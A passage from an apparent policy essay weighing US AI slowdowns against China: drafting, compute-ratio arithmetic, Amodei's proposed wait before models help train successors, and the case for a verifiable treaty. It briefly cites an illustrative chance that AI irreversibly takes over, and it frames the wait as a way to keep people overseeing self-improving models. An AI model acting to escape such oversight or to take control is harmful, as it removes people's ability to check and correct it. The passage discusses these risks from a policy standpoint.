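Another problem is that the limit treats China's speed as independent of America's. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk in December 2026, argues that Chinese labs are like cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. It uses "drafting" to mean everything they gain from following, including distillation, cheaper training data and proven methods. The article estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs lose some of that benefit.

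The ChinaTalk article considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, the government restricts what companies can use, such as compute or AI for research. The article concludes that this would lose the United States a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it, partly because capability depends on multiples of compute. In the second, companies keep building at full speed but hold each new model back for longer safety tests.

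Holding models back might even lengthen the true lead, which is about nine months, including two from unreleased models. Suppose American companies kept each model for another six months before releasing it. If Chinese labs stayed seven months behind public releases, they would be 15 months behind the best internal models. But their own compute should let them stay within 13 or 14 months, so the true lead would stop growing there. The lead in released models would meanwhile shrink to five or six months, and anyone comparing public models would think China was catching up.

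The calculation depends on how much Chinese labs gain from American models, and estimates vary widely. A delay would deprive them of less if the new defences against distillation work, because less would already be getting through. But hiding a model's reasoning may not be enough to prevent distillation. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, an answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions.

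Delays might have the most effect in programming, where, in ChinaTalk's view, China has gained most from following closely behind the leading labs. One campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. Automated research and cyberattacks depend on the same skills, so these are good areas in which to slow a rival down.

But a release delay doesn't slow the growth of AI's abilities, and it doesn't protect against a model misbehaving inside the company that built it. American labs would also lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

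### A cut once or slower growth every year

A restriction can halve a company's compute once and let it grow as fast as before, or it can leave the company's current compute alone and slow its growth from then on. People easily confuse the two. The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese effective compute over time, starting at 16 and assuming China's keeps growing thirteenfold a year.

| American policy | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
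|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Give up half the compute once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Grow 6.5-fold a year instead of thirteenfold | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The single cut shortens the lead by about three months, however long the cut lasts. Slower growth shortens it by about the same amount in the first year and keeps shortening it until, after four years, the lead is gone and China moves ahead. A law that fixes the share of compute companies may use for research is a single cut, at least in its direct effect. A law that holds yearly growth below the rival's has to end at some point, unless the rival slows too.

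China's growth would probably fall if America slowed down, since some of China's better methods come from America. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that if America halted completely, China would need about a year to catch up. That is longer than the present gap, which the paper puts at four to eight months, because Chinese labs would have no newer American work to copy. The formula gives 13 months if China's methods keep improving at the usual rate, and 24 if only its training compute grows.

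The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If Chinese spies can steal the best model soon after it exists, America gains little by racing to build it. Using a slowdown to improve security might leave America with a larger lead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

### A wait before models build models

At the end of November, Amodei proposed a specific speed limit in a second essay. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without people understanding what is going on.

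Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports the idea but finds the wait too short. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of that length from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in place throughout. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

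A seven-month lead is long enough to allow a two-month delay even if China doesn't slow down at all, but a five-month delay would leave only two months. The AI Futures Project suggests going further and allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research, which would use up much more of the lead.

The wait restricts what American companies do with a new model in their own laboratories, but they could still release the model to customers. A Chinese lab with access through a reseller could then use it for research before the company that made it could. The AI Futures Project likes that the public would get models before they speed up research, because society would have time to respond. But this is a drawback in the race with China, unless companies can keep Chinese labs from getting access.

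Other objections concern who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He also doubts that the industry should police itself. The November proposal partly addresses the concern about self-policing, because it would give the government power to block dangerous training and releases.

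Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain it, including three chip bills. But Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. IFP supports building the ability to slow down, but warns that "pacing" could mean many different policies and that delaying more advanced AI also delays its benefits.

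### Three days against seven months

Most safety rules under discussion would slow companies down far less than a waiting period. Alexander looked at bills that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. The tests might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he gives for training GPT-6. People at AI labs suggested that complexity, staff and delay could raise the total to 1% of the training cost. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%, and the combined 2% would reduce America's tenfold compute advantage to 9.8-fold.

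Under the lead formula, that shortens the lead by about three days. Alexander's estimate of the training cost now looks much too high. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, renting 100,000 GPUs for seven months costs about $2 billion, so the tests alone would come to around 1% of that. But even rules that raised costs by 10% would shorten the lead by only two weeks, compared with seven and a half months if chip sales lowered the ratio from ten to two.

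It is therefore odd to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting large chip exports, as Alexander accuses David Sacks of doing. But the comparison doesn't cover rules that make labs wait. If a test holds up training for a month, the lab loses a month, however little the test costs.

### If returns hold, flatten or compound

The table compares a chip policy that doubles the compute ratio with a three-month American pause during which China continues as before. Returns "hold" if the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps rising 14 points a year, and "flatten" if it rises only 6. They "compound" if automated research raises the pace to about 27 points a year, as METR's findings at Anthropic would imply for the whole frontier. This last case assumes that new methods reach both countries at once.

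| Returns | Doubling the compute ratio adds | A three-month pause costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 months, or 4 points | 3 months, or 3.5 points |
| Flatten | 3 months, or 1.6 points | 3 months, or 1.5 points |
| Compound | 2 months, or 4 points | 3 months, or 7 points |

If returns hold or flatten, a government could roughly offset a short pause with stricter chip controls. If they flatten, the pause sacrifices little capability, but it is still a three-month delay for anyone who cares about reaching a threshold first.

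If returns compound, a pause loses almost twice as much capability as the chip policy gains. A pause would also be most useful then, because people would have the least time to check each model before it helped build the next. A country that slowed down alone would therefore lose the most when it had the best reason to slow down. The way to avoid this is for both countries to slow down.

### The case for an agreement

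The AI Futures Project thinks America could gain at most a year by slowing down alone, but years or even decades through an agreement. In one of its examples, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75% if America races ahead, and around 40% if it regulates carefully while staying ahead of China. These numbers are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, a one-year lead is a poor substitute for a treaty.

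Lifland and Amodei disagree about what should come first. Amodei wants democracies to extend their lead, coordinate among themselves, and seek a global arrangement as far as possible. Lifland wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

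Neither government has shown much enthusiasm for Amodei's call. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected it with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, says that Beijing does take the risks seriously and is planning a lot of regulation, but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. A plan whose first stage is to hold China back is therefore a difficult opening for talks. The two governments had planned to begin a dialogue on AI safety in November.

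An agreement would also have to deal with hidden chips. Suppose both countries stopped, but one secretly kept a twentieth of the effective compute behind today's best models. If its methods improved threefold a year, it would need 2.7 years to reach today's frontier, so the agreement would still gain a lot of time even if inspectors missed a few percent of the chips. If its methods improved 24-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic, it would need only 11 months, although it would struggle to improve that fast with so few chips for experiments. Chips that sat idle or served customers during the agreement would be another danger, because both sides could use them for AI research as soon as the agreement broke down.

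Alexander points out that location tags on chips would help monitor a pause as well as stop smugglers. They would work best while China depends on American hardware. If China runs more of its AI on Huawei's chips, an agreement would depend more on Beijing letting inspectors count those too.
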